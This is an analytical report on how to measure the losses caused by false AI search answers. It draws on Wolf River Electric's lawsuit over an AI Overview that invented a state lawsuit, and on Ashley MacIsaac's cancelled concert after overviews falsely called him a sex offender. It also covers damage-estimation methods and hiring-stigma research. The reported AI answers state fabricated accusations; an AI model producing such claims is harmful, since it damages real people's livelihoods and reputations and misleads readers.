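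Readers who believe false AI answers are rarely identified, so Starbuck's case against Google provides little evidence of how often people believe them. Google objects that Starbuck names nobody who was misled. That objection may matter in court, where he has to prove his case, but it is weak evidence about how many people believed the claims.

### A direct test with a false answer about a firm

None of these experiments showed people a false accusation against a firm and recorded whether they still chose it. Researchers could do this with 3,000 homeowners and two invented kitchen fitters with similar prices and reviews. Each participant would look up both firms on realistic search pages and then pick one to ask for a quote. The pages for the first firm would come in three versions, assigned at random:

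1. An AI answer with the false claim that the firm takes deposits and disappears.
2. The same AI answer, with that sentence replaced by a correct one.
3. Ordinary search results with no AI answer.

Comparing the first group with each of the others gives the effect under two different counterfactuals. The share of buyers whom the claim puts off is:

put-off share = 1 − (share choosing the firm after the false answer / share choosing it in the comparison group)

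If 50% of the comparison group choose the firm but only 37.5% of those shown the false answer do, the put-off share is 25%. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% range is about 17% to 32%, which is much narrower than the factor of two or four assumed in the loss calculation.

Using two similar firms means the experiment needs fewer participants. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 37.5% requires about 240 people per group, compared with about 2,000 for a fall from 10% to 7.5%. But it is easy to change the mind of someone choosing between two nearly identical firms. A second version in which the accused firm is clearly cheaper or better reviewed would show how much of the effect remains when customers have a reason to prefer it.

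The links in the AI answer should work and lead to pages that don't support the accusation, so that the researchers can see who checks and whether checking helps. Questions about belief should come after the choice, because asking earlier would draw attention to the claim. The researchers should also test milder falsehoods, such as an expired licence or a permanent closure, and tell participants at the end that the firms were fictional. Wang and colleagues paid each participant $2.50 for about ten minutes. At that rate, 3,000 participants would cost $7,500, though recruiting people who are actually about to buy a kitchen would cost more.

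Participants still lose nothing if an imaginary purchase goes wrong. Researchers could make the choice matter by using real window cleaners who have agreed to take part, and giving some participants a voucher for the one they choose.

The same design works for hiring and newspapers. Recruiters could choose between two similar applicants after reading an AI answer that falsely links one of them to a dismissal for misconduct. To study blame, researchers could show readers an AI answer that attributes an invented story to a newspaper, tell them the story is false, and ask how much they trust the newspaper and the AI system. A comparison group would see the same story without the newspaper's name. If the first group trusts the newspaper less than the second, readers are blaming it for a story it never published.

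## Estimating what an organisation lost

Experiments can estimate how many customers a false answer would deter. A company that an AI system has misdescribed can also look for the loss in its own records. Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar contractor that an AI Overview linked to a nonexistent state lawsuit, has done this, and its figures for the loss range from under $400,000 to $210 million.

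### Wolf River Electric v. Google

According to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes the company's complaint, the overview stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River for allegedly misleading customers about savings, using high-pressure tactics and tricking homeowners into contracts with hidden fees. The attorney general had never sued the company. Wolf River's employees discovered the claim around 2 September 2024.

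The overview cited four pages, none of which reported a lawsuit against Wolf River. Two were a Star Tribune article about hidden fees in solar sales and a customer's review on the website Angie's List. The other two, a 2022 announcement by the attorney general and a local news article about it, concerned a real lawsuit against other solar businesses and lenders and did not mention Wolf River.

Related searches produced different versions of the story. One dated the lawsuit to March 2024, when the attorney general had actually sued four solar lenders. Another listed Wolf River as one of the lenders, though it doesn't lend money, and said the state had recovered over $300,000 for consumers. Google's autocomplete suggested some of these searches, such as the company's name followed by "lawsuit Minnesota settlement". Users saw a note that generative AI is experimental only if they clicked "Show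 more".

In March 2025 Wolf River sued for defamation and listed business it had just lost.

| Date in 2025 | What the company lost | Value | Reason the customer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Contract for 32 solar panels | $39,680 | Lawsuits he had found on Google |
| 4 March | Proposal for a solar system | $26,400 | Had read online that the attorney general was suing |
| 5 March | Contract for 104 solar panels | $150,000 | Google's claims, despite the chief executive's reassurance |
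| 11 March | Solar and lighting projects for a non-profit | $174,044 | "Several lawsuits in the last year" |

The amounts for the four customers add up to $390,124. One of them had refused a proposal, and the total without that customer is $363,724. *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, gives a total of $388,000 in terminated contracts.

A letter that Google received with the complaint put Wolf River's damages at $24.7 million for 2024 alone. In June 2025 the company estimated them at between $110 million and $210 million. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports both figures and the dispute over which court should hear the case. Google moved the case from state to federal court on 9 June 2025, but its 30-day deadline for doing so had started on 14 March, when the letter made clear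 that more than $75,000 was at stake. Judge Jeffrey Bryan therefore sent the case back to Minnesota's state court on 9 January 2026, without having to decide whether the company's figures were right.

Google told the New York Times that it had acted quickly to fix the problem. Yet in November 2025, a search for the company's name and "complaint" still produced the claim about a lawsuit.

### Testing the $24.7 million

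The $24.7 million does not include the contracts in the table, because that figure is for 2024 and Wolf River lost the contracts in March 2025. The Star reports that sales staff noticed more cancellations in late 2024, and that former customers told them Google searches were the reason. But the complaint doesn't give a dollar value for any of those cancellations.

The March losses, about $43,000 a day over nine days, still allow a rough check. At that rate, Wolf River would have lost $5.2 million between the day its employees discovered the claim and the end of 2024. The claim may have appeared earlier, but not by much, because Google only made AI Overviews a standard part of American search on 15 May 2024 (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, 2026). Counting from that date, the loss would be $10 million. A loss of $24.7 million would mean that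 the company lost about another $1.50 of business for every dollar it could trace if the claim appeared in May, or $3.70 if it appeared in September.

That is possible, since a customer who reads the claim before asking for a quote may never contact the company. Vladimir Marchenko, the chief executive, also told the New York Times that competitors had brought up the supposed lawsuit with potential clients. In February 2025 a Reddit user repeated the claim, and by 12 March the thread appeared among Google's ordinary results for the company's name and "lawsuit". Wolf River could therefore have lost customers who heard the claim from a competitor or on Reddit and never saw the overview. The overview would still have caused those losses if the competitor or Reddit user got the story from Google.

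The nine days in March may not be typical, though, because a company preparing a lawsuit has a reason to look hard for examples. The $24.7 million looks high for a company of this size. In a press release for its tenth anniversary, Wolf River Electric counted more than 1,000 commercial and 5,000 residential clients, or about 100 and 500 a year. If a commercial system costs $150,000 and a home system $39,680, like the two contracts in the table, its sales averaged about $35 million a year. The company would then have lost about 70% of a year's sales in less than eight months. Its 2024 sales were probably above the ten-year average, because it had grown into the state's largest solar contractor, but a loss this big should still be obvious in its accounts.

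The New York Times describes the $24.7 million as lost sales, so the lost margin would be much smaller: $7.9 million at the kitchen firm's margin of 32%. The range of $110 million to $210 million equals four and a half to eight and a half years of losses at the 2024 rate, so it presumably includes future losses or other kinds of damages. In its letter, Wolf River also claimed presumed damages, which do not require proof of a specific financial loss.

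Some of any fall in sales may have been unrelated to Google. American home solar installations fell by 31% in 2024. The *Solar Market Insight Report 2024 Year in Review*, from the industry's trade association, SEIA, attributes this to a shrinking Californian market and high interest rates. California does not explain the whole decline, since installations there rose by 7% in the third quarter while they were down in most states, according to SEIA's *US Solar Market Insight* (2024). SEIA's *Solar Adds More New Capacity to the Grid in 2024* reports that commercial solar grew by 8% over the year.

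Wolf River sells to both homes and businesses, so the right benchmark depends on the mix. If each made up half its sales, the national trend alone would predict a fall of about 12%. If homes made up 80%, it would predict 23%. (SEIA measures the capacity of new installations, which is only a rough guide to revenue.)

### Five estimates from the same sales records

In an invented example, a solar installer sold 50 systems a month before a false claim about it appeared and 30 a month afterwards. Average monthly sales at five similar firms fell from 40 to 32 over the same period. Three customers a month told the installer they were leaving because of the claim, and each lost sale cost it $12,000 in margin.

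| Method | Calculation | Lost sales a month | Lost margin a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced cancellations | Number of customers who mention the claim | 3 | $36,000 |
| Before-and-after | 50 − 30 | 20 | $240,000 |
| Comparison firms | 32 − 30 | 2 | $24,000 |
| Difference-in-differences, in sales | (50 − 30) − (40 − 32) | 12 | $144,000 |
| Difference-in-differences, in proportions | 50 × (32 / 40) − 30 | 10 | $120,000 |

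The largest estimate is ten times the smallest, so someone who wants a particular answer can probably find a method that gives it.

Traced cancellations are the best evidence that the claim caused a particular loss, especially if the customer sends a screenshot, as one of Wolf River's did. But most people don't explain why they went elsewhere. If 30% of customers put off by the claim say so, the three traced customers would mean 3 / 0.30 = 10 lost sales. The installer could estimate that share by phoning people who asked for a quote and didn't buy, but this would miss everyone who never asked for one. Tracing can also count too many losses, because a customer having second thoughts about an expensive contract may use a lawsuit as an excuse.

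A before-and-after comparison counts the effects of everything else that changed, including interest rates, as effects of the claim. Comparing the installer with other firms in the same months avoids this, but counts any permanent difference between the firms as an effect of the claim. The installer used to sell ten more systems a month than the others, so if it sells two fewer afterwards, this comparison puts its loss at two a month instead of twelve.

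Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. It subtracts the comparison firms' fall in sales from the installer's fall, which removes both market-wide changes and permanent differences between firms. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the false claim the installer's sales would have changed in the same way as the others'. Nobody can check this directly, but an analyst can look at whether the firms' sales moved together in the months before the claim, and should be suspicious of the result if they didn't.

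The table has two versions because "in the same way" can mean by the same number of sales or by the same percentage. If the whole market shrinks by a fifth, a firm that sells 50 systems will usually lose more sales than a firm that sells 40, so the percentage version is more sensible here. The choice matters more when the firms differ greatly in size.

The comparison firms may also have gained from the false claim. Suppose the five firms are local rivals and 80% of the installer's lost customers go to them. Without the claim, they would have averaged about 30.7 sales a month instead of 32, the installer would have sold about 38.3, and its true loss would be 8.3 sales instead of 10. Firms in another state would not pick up these customers, but a comparison with them might miss something that affected every local firm. For example, the attorney general's real lawsuits against solar companies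 in Minnesota could have made homeowners wary of the whole trade. It seems better to use both kinds of comparison firm and report both results.

### Building a better comparison

Five firms chosen by hand may be a poor match. The synthetic control method builds a comparison from a weighted average of many firms. If S₁ₜ is the misdescribed firm's sales in month t and Sⱼₜ is the sales of comparison firm j, the analyst picks weights wⱼ that minimise

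Σ (S₁ₜ − Σ wⱼSⱼₜ)²

over the months before the false claim. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The loss in each later month is the weighted average minus the firm's actual sales. If 60% of one firm plus 40% of another tracked the installer closely for three years, the same mixture is a reasonable guess at what the installer would have sold afterwards.

The method needs a long sales history and comparison firms, some with higher sales than the misdescribed firm and some with lower. Wolf River is the largest contractor in the state, so no weighted average of smaller companies can match its sales. An analyst could instead use each firm's sales as a percentage of its own earlier average, or add large contractors from outside the state.

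The analyst can also use a synthetic control for a simple test of whether the result could be chance. The analyst repeats the calculation for each comparison firm, as if the false claim had been about that firm. If there are 19 comparison firms and the misdescribed firm shows the biggest loss of the 20, the probability of that happening by chance is about one in 20.

### What AI Overviews cost Wikipedia

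Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used difference-in-differences to measure how many visits Wikipedia loses when Google answers a question itself. Their design is a good model for measuring losses from misdescription, although the loss they studied had a different cause. Google launched AI Overviews for American users in May 2024 and did not bring them to the European Union by default until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. The researchers therefore compared about half a million English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions.

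| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, compared with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, compared with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Visits to the English articles fell to 0.8430 of their earlier level, and visits to the German articles fell to 0.8916. Comparing the English articles only with their own earlier level would mean attributing the whole fall of almost 16% to AI Overviews. Dividing 0.8430 by 0.8916 instead gives 0.9455, a relative drop of 5.45%. The same calculation with the French articles gives 4.82%. The researchers, whose statistical model gives the same results, estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month.

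The estimate depends heavily on whether it compares numbers or proportions. English articles lost 663 visits each and German ones 68. Subtracting one from the other would suggest that AI Overviews had reduced visits to the English articles by 14%, but that is mostly because English Wikipedia is so much bigger.

Two of the researchers' choices are worth copying in a study of misdescribed firms. They selected articles using only data from before May 2024, so the later fall in traffic could not affect the selection. They also filled the gaps in Wikipedia's data, which leave out monthly counts below ten, in the way that made the effect look smaller. A study of small firms would have many months with few or no sales, and it should set its rule for handling them before anyone looks at the results.

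The figures of 5.45% and 4.82% come from the October 2026 version. An earlier version, which used other languages for comparison, reported a drop of about 15% in daily traffic, so citations of the study should specify the version.

### Why the randomised experiment found a larger effect

In Agarwal and Sen's browser-extension experiment, overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, about seven times the effect on Wikipedia.

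Most of the gap is probably due to the percentages' different denominators. The 38% applies only to searches that would have shown an overview. The 5.45% is an average over all visits to English Wikipedia from search engines, including visits from countries without overviews, from other search engines, and from Google searches that showed no overview. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic is American, and Google has about 90% of the search market. If overviews appeared on 42% of searches, as they did for Agarwal and Sen's volunteers, they affected roughly 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.42 = 15% of the visits. A 5.45% drop overall would then mean a 36% drop in visits from the affected searches.

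The close match is partly luck. During 2024, Google was still changing how often overviews appeared and introducing them in more countries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also suggest that Wikipedia may lose less traffic than other sites, and that people who volunteer for an experiment may be unusually active users. A similar confusion could easily arise with misdescription. A false claim might put off 25% of the buyers who read it but reduce the firm's total sales by only 2%, because few buyers read it.

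Random assignment removes the need to assume parallel trends, because chance decides who sees the overview. It would be unethical to show a false accusation about a real firm to a random half of its customers, but something similar already happens by accident when the same search produces the false claim for some people and not for others. If the software writes each answer afresh, as the Berlin court described, a provider could compare what the two groups did next, such as how often they clicked through to the firm's website.

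In the kitchen example, 180 of the 1,200 AI answers each month contain the false claim. If 15% of people who see the claim go on to the firm's site, compared with 20% of those who don't, about 490 false answers, less than three months' worth, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The provider would have to compare people who typed the same query, because people who search for "scam" differ from other searchers and also get more false answers. It could then estimate lost visits without asking anyone what they believed, but the firm would still have to work out how many sales those visits would have led to.

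### The false bankruptcy of United Airlines

For a company on the stock market, the share price can show the effect of a false story within minutes. In September 2008 a six-year-old article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced online, and investors mistook it for news of a second bankruptcy. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) reports that the shares fell by as much as 76% before the exchange halted trading. They partly recovered once investors learned the truth, but ended the day 11.2% below the previous close.

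Economists analyse such episodes with an event study. They first estimate how the company's shares usually move with the market, and then calculate the part of the day's change that this doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market does not move, and β is how much the share usually moves for each 1% move in the market. Suppose a company is worth $2 billion, its α is zero and its β is 1.5. If its shares fall by 4% on a day when the market falls by 1%, the expected fall is 1.5% and the abnormal return is −2.5%, a loss of $50 million in market value.

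Carvalho and colleagues found that United's shares stayed below the level their model predicted for several trading days after the correction. Shares in other major airlines also suffered, so an analyst who had used those airlines as comparison firms would have underestimated the harm to United. When rivals gain the lost customers, the same method overestimates the harm.

An event study requires a date on which investors learned the false news. United's story had one, but an AI system that gives a false answer to a few hundred people a month causes no sudden shock that could be dated. Share prices also measure what investors expect, not what customers did. People who sold United's shares at the lowest price lost a lot of money even if the airline lost no passengers. Most companies, including nearly all small firms, have no share price to study.

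### Restaurant ratings

Research on online reviews comes closer to the situation of a small firm. Yelp rounds a restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star, so two restaurants with nearly identical averages, 3.24 and 3.26, appear with three stars and three and a half. Luca (2011), in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, used this rounding to compare restaurants in Seattle and found that an extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9%. The effect appeared at independent restaurants but not at chains.

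Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, applied the same idea to restaurants in San Francisco. An extra half star made a restaurant sell out 19 percentage points more often, and the effect was larger when customers had less information from other sources.

This method, known as regression discontinuity, estimates the effect as

average outcome just above the cut-off − average outcome just below it

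Its main weakness is that the result applies only to firms near a cut-off. Restaurant owners could also bias the comparison by posting fake reviews to get above the cut-off.

Both studies suggest that a false answer will hurt an unfamiliar firm more than a famous one, because its customers have little other information. The size of the loss is harder to infer from these studies. Extending Luca's estimate to a fall from five stars to one gives a loss of at most 36% of revenue, about half of what Wolf River's claim implies. But an accusation of fraud is worse than a bad review, and someone spending $40,000 on solar panels has more to lose than someone choosing a restaurant. The ratings research is therefore a reason to ask Wolf River for its accounts, but it can't show that the company's figure is wrong.

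### Using correction dates as a natural experiment

If a false claim drives customers away from a firm, some should come back when the AI company corrects the claim. The date of a correction could therefore serve as a natural experiment, a change that divides firms into groups almost as randomly as a researcher would.

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, show why it matters who chooses the date from which a change is measured. They studied whether people who use ChatGPT make fewer searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo. Measured from the week a household adopted ChatGPT, searches first rose and later fell by about 39%. But households choose when to adopt ChatGPT, and may do so because they suddenly have a lot to look up. The researchers therefore also measured from 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. They compared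 households that gained the feature that day with households that had used Google's Gemini. They detected no overall change in searches, though searches fell by 36% among households that had previously searched less.

A misdescribed firm is most likely to complain after an unusually bad month, and the next month will usually be better even if nobody corrects the AI answer. Comparing firms that complained with firms that didn't would count this recovery as an effect of the correction.

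A better comparison uses only firms that complained and relies on delays in correction that are unrelated to their sales. Suppose 40 firms report false claims in February. Because of a backlog, the AI company corrects the answers about 20 of them at the start of March and the other 20 at the start of June. Firms in both groups averaged 50 customer enquiries a month before March. From March to May, those in the first group average 56 and those in the second 51. The correction raised enquiries by 56 / 51 − 1, or about 10%, so firms in the first group had been losing an average of about five enquiries a month to the false claims. The second group should see a similar rise after the June correction, which would test the result again.

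This works only if the backlog is unrelated to sales. If the AI company prioritises firms with lawyers, or those with the biggest losses, the two groups will differ from the start. An update that corrects many answers at once would avoid this, because no single firm influences its date. Updates can also introduce errors on dates that no firm chose, so an auditor who regularly asks the AI about the same firms could measure both the damage when a false claim appears and the recovery when it disappears.

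The announced date of a correction may not be the real one. Wolf River's experience shows how a claim can survive under a different search term, and the Munich overviews changed from one week to the next. An auditor should test several searches every day and estimate

log(enquiriesᵢₜ) = aᵢ + bₜ − δ × false shareᵢₜ

where false shareᵢₜ is the share of answers about firm i in month t that contain the claim. The term aᵢ absorbs permanent differences between firms, bₜ absorbs changes that affect all of them, and δ measures the harm. With δ = 0.2, going from no false answers to a false claim in half of them would cut enquiries by about 10%.

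Some of the harm will also outlast the correction. Google can remove a sentence from an overview, but competitors may keep repeating it and the Reddit thread stays online. United's shares took days to recover from a story that investors already knew was false. The rise in enquiries after a correction is therefore more likely to understate the loss than overstate it.

A single small firm can hardly ever detect its own loss this way. Suppose the kitchen firm normally makes 20 sales a month and the false claim reduces that by 1.35. If customers arrive independently, chance alone moves monthly sales by about 4.5 in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the firm would need about 172 months (more than 14 years) of records on each side of the correction. With two groups of 20 such firms, one corrected earlier than the other, about 17 months on each side would be enough.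 A study with only three months on each side would need about 230 firms, so it would depend on an AI company or a regulator that keeps a list of corrections and their dates.

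## Estimating what a person lost

Most private people have no record comparable to the monthly sales figures that even a small kitchen firm has. They might look for a job every few years and for a flat even less often, so they have no normal month to compare a bad one with. Someone who usually gets an interview from one application in five still has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting none from ten, so a run of rejections is weak evidence that an AI answer harmed them.

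People who turn someone down also rarely explain why. A landlord with ten applicants just picks another one. An American employer who rejects an applicant because of a screening company's background report has to tell the applicant about the report, but this rule doesn't cover an AI answer the employer read. Self-employed people are slightly easier to study because they have bookings that customers can cancel.

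### Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert

Ashley MacIsaac is a fiddler from Nova Scotia who has won three Junos, Canada's main music awards. He had agreed to play for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, on 19 December 2025. The First Nation cancelled the concert after members of the community saw AI Overviews that described him as a sex offender and complained, according to National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026). The overviews falsely said that he had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac has said that the details came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname, the Canadian radio station CKOM reported.

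Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026. Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google after AI Overview* breaks the $1.5 million he sought into $500,000 each in general, aggravated and punitive damages. General damages compensate for the harm itself, aggravated damages for conduct that made it worse, and punitive damages punish the defendant, so at least a third of the sum does not measure a loss. He also argued that Google was responsible for "foreseeable republication", meaning that readers of the overview would predictably pass its claims on. MacIsaac dropped the case on 29 July, so no court put a value on his loss. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that the notice contained no further details, so the public doesn't know whether Google paid him anything.

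The concert is the only lost booking that became public. If its fee was $10,000 (an invented figure), the general damages would equal the fees from 50 such concerts. That may not be too much, because general damages also cover MacIsaac's reputation, and any promoter who read the overview and hired another fiddler would have had no reason to tell him. He learned why this concert was cancelled only because the First Nation showed him the text. It later apologised for the harm to his "reputation and livelihood".

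An analyst could look for silent losses by comparing the booking enquiries MacIsaac received with those of similar performers, as in the solar installer example. The analyst would need to treat the months before and after December 2025 separately, because newspapers reported that month that the claims were false. The coverage probably reassured some promoters, but it also put his name next to sex offences in many more articles.

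### Job applicants with a criminal record

An employee has no bookings to compare, but experiments can show how employers react to an accusation. In the best-known of these, *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2003), Pager sent two white and two black male students, all aged 23, to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee between June and December 2001. The students in each same-race pair applied to the same employers a day apart with similar qualifications, but one reported a cocaine conviction and 18 months in prison. They swapped roles every week to even out differences in looks or manner.

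The white pair applied to 150 employers and received callbacks 34% of the time without a record and 17% of the time with one. The black pair applied to 200 employers and received callbacks 14% of the time without a record. *Incarceration Stigma, Race, and Labor Market Exclusion* reports that they received callbacks 5% of the time with one. The record therefore reduced callbacks by half for the white applicants and by nearly two-thirds for the black applicants, though the difference between those reductions could be due to chance. The estimate for the white applicants is also uncertain, because with 150 employers the true reduction could plausibly be anything from a quarter to two-thirds.

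*The Edge of Stigma* (Uggen, Vuolo and colleagues, 2014) later used a similar design with a much milder record. Pairs of testers applied for 300 entry-level jobs, and one of each pair reported an arrest for disorderly conduct that had not led to a conviction. Reporting the arrest lowered callback rates by about four percentage points. In interviews, employers said they presumed people innocent after an arrest but regarded a conviction as more certain. An AI answer that falsely reports a conviction will therefore probably do more damage than one that falsely reports an arrest.

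Proof of innocence may not fully repair the damage. *Two Studies of Legal Stigma* (Schwartz and Skolnick, 1962) tested employers' reactions to applicants for an unskilled hotel job. Pager recounts that employers were less likely to consider a man acquitted of assault than a man with no record, even when the acquitted man's application included a letter from the judge confirming the acquittal. *Exonerated but forever tarnished* (Jarrett, 2013) describes a survey of 86 Canadian psychology students that found lingering stigma towards people with overturned convictions. Some employers might likewise remain wary of a person after a false AI answer about them is corrected.

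### When only some employers see the accusation

In Pager's experiment, the applicants themselves told every employer about the conviction. An AI answer affects only the employers who look up the applicant and receive a version with the false claim. If c is the callback rate without the claim, s is the share of employers who read it, and d is the proportion by which it reduces their callbacks, then

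callback rate with the claim = c × (1 − s × d)

Suppose half of employers look up applicants and 30% of the answers they see contain a false conviction, so s is 0.15. Pager's figures for white applicants give a c of 0.34 and a d of 0.5, so the callback rate falls from 34% to about 31.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, one person would need to send about 5,300 applications while the claim was online and another 5,300 while it wasn't.

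The financial loss depends on how much longer the search takes. Suppose the applicant sends ten applications a week, receives an offer from one callback in ten, takes the first offer and earns $800 a week. The search takes 2.9 weeks on average without the false claim and 3.2 weeks with it, which costs about $190 in wages. If every employer read the claim, the search would take 5.9 weeks and cost about $2,350. Someone who settles for a job that pays $50 a week less loses $2,600 in the first year alone, so a study should follow people's earnings after they find work.

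Schwartz and Skolnick also found that malpractice suits did little damage to doctors' careers, possibly because few patients knew about the suits, whereas every employer in the hotel experiment knew about the applicant's record. But the doctors reported their own losses and may have understated them.

An average can also hide a large loss to one person. A cashier has hundreds of possible employers, but a university hospital doctor has only a few. Suppose a doctor has a 20% chance of getting a senior post that pays $40,000 a year more than their current one for ten years, and that chance would halve if the appointment committee read the false claim. The expected loss is $6,000 if the committee has a 15% chance of reading the claim, but $40,000 if it does read it.

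It is also unclear whether reading a false conviction in an AI answer would halve callbacks. Employers may doubt an AI more than an applicant's own admission. But an employer who believes the AI may conclude that the applicant hid the conviction. Pager also cites surveys in which employers objected more to violent and property crimes than to drug crimes, and MacIsaac and Bernklau were falsely accused of sexual offences.

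An applicant who doesn't know about the claim can't answer it. Pager (2009), in *Sequencing Disadvantage*, stresses the importance of rapport between applicants and employers and finds that employers' reluctance to discuss a criminal record seems to especially harm black applicants who have one. An official background check could clear the applicant, and *The Edge of Stigma* cites a 2010 survey in which 73% of employers ran one for every position. But an employer may reject someone before running one. In the Milwaukee study, only four of the 350 employers contacted the references.

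To measure how many employers look applicants up, researchers could apply for jobs under invented, very rare names, each with a simple personal web page. Google Search Console would show how often each page appeared in search results. Counting visits to the pages would undercount these searches, because many people read only the AI answer.

### Damages without proof of loss

Reputational losses are hard to document, so courts sometimes award damages without proof of loss. In most American states, a person can win a libel case without showing any particular financial loss. However, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications*, a private person who sues over a matter of public concern and proves only negligence must show damage to reputation and a resulting financial loss or distress. This requirement doesn't apply if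 the matter is private, or if the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

According to the same article, one answer to one user will usually do limited damage, but it will do more if that user is deciding whether to hire the person. The article adds that a court can hold the original speaker liable when readers predictably repeat the accusation, which was MacIsaac's argument about the concert. But a jury can't work out the size of a loss from the presumption that one exists.

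English law requires more evidence at the start. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant must show that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. In the leading case, *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), a man sued over British newspaper reports of his former wife's allegations of domestic abuse. The Supreme Court ruled that a judge must consider the actual effect of the words as well as their tendency to damage a reputation. But the judge did not have to identify a reader who thought less of Lachaux. He could infer the effect from the gravity of the allegations, the size of the readership, and the likelihood that readers included people who knew Lachaux or would meet him later.

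This test needs much of the same information as the loss calculations. It is fairly easy to judge how grave an AI answer is, but we often don't know how many people read it or who they were. A false claim that a teacher abused children could do more harm if 20 parents at the school read it than if 2,000 strangers in another country did. Some misdescriptions are embarrassing but would probably fail the test however many people read them. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes a website that quoted Binns, an Oxford professor, on whether an AI-generated Hagrid could replace the actor in Harry Potter films. He remembered no such interview, and the site placed him at Cambridge.

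A court award is also an unreliable guide to the size of a loss. National Post reports that Quebec's appeal court ordered Google to pay a businessman $1.5 million, the same amount that MacIsaac sought. Google had kept a link to a false claim that the businessman had been convicted of child molestation, even after he gave it proof that he hadn't. That case involved a search result and Google's failure to act on a complaint, so the sum isn't a standard award for a false accusation.

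### Paying to correct a reputation

Some experts in American trials estimate what it would cost to repair a reputation. Ashlee Humphreys, a professor at Northwestern University, has used a method that broadly follows this formula:

repair cost = impressions × receptive share × corrective messages per person × cost per message

In January 2024 Humphreys testified for the writer E. Jean Carroll, who had accused Donald Trump of sexual assault. The case concerned two statements by Trump denying it, which the judge had already found defamatory. CBS News' *Trump's comments about E. Jean Carroll caused up to $12.1 million* (2024) reports that Humphreys counted up to 104,132,285 impressions (showings of a statement to one person) on the first day of each article, post or broadcast, and up to 24,788,657 people who probably believed the claims. She put the cost of repairing Carroll's reputation at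 between $7.3 million and $12.1 million. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s comments about E. Jean Carroll sexual assault cost her $12 million* reports that people might need to see a correction as many as seven times. The upper estimate is about 49 cents per believer, or seven cents per message if each person sees seven.

A month earlier, Humphreys had testified for Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss, two Georgia election workers whom Rudy Giuliani had defamed. The table combines figures from Good Morning America's *Fixing plaintiffs' reputations will cost up to $47M, says expert* (2023) and KQED's *Trump Ordered to Pay $83 Million for Defaming Columnist*.

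| | Carroll | Freeman and Moss together |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated repair cost | $7.3–12.1 million | $17.8–47.4 million |
| Award for reputation | $11 million | $33.2 million |
| Award for emotional harm | $7.3 million | $40 million |
| Punitive damages | $65 million | $75 million |

Both awards for reputation fall within Humphreys' range, which suggests that the juries took her figures seriously. But punitive damages make up 78% of Carroll's total and about half of the other, so estimates of harm based on awards should exclude them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed Carroll's full $83.3 million.

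The method gives strange results for a small audience. Suppose 2,000 AI answers falsely state that a physiotherapist lost her licence for assaulting a patient. If each answer reaches a different person, a quarter of them are receptive, and each needs five corrections at three cents apiece, the repair cost is

2,000 × 0.25 × 5 × $0.03 = $75

Losing a single patient could cost her more than that. Nobody outside the AI company knows who those 500 people are, and $75 would be enough only if an advertiser could find them. Sending five messages to all 500,000 residents of her city would cost $75,000. The AI company might be able to reach the readers for almost nothing if its logs show which accounts received the answer.

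The number of corrections per person is another weak point, because assuming seven instead of one multiplies the total by seven. In *GOLO, LLC v. Goli Nutrition Inc.*, a trademark dispute between two companies selling weight-loss products, an expert assumed that one corrective impression would cancel one misleading one. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware excluded his estimate because he gave no basis for the assumption. The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which an expert had used published research to arrive at three. The judge also pointed out that GOLO would never have to spend the money on corrections.

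Counting impressions overstates the number of readers if the same people see a story several times, and it doesn't show how many of them already disliked the person. Michigan Public's *A defiant Trump is on display in the first week* (2024) reports that Trump's lawyers argued that public opinion of Carroll could not be attributed solely to his two statements. They showed the jury hostile tweets from the hours before he first commented. An analyst would similarly have to separate the effect of an AI answer from that of other web pages about the same accusation.

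A more basic objection is that the cost of correcting a false claim is separate from the loss it causes. Someone can lose a job because one employer read a false claim that is cheap to correct. Correcting a claim that millions read and ignored could be expensive, even though its subject lost nothing.

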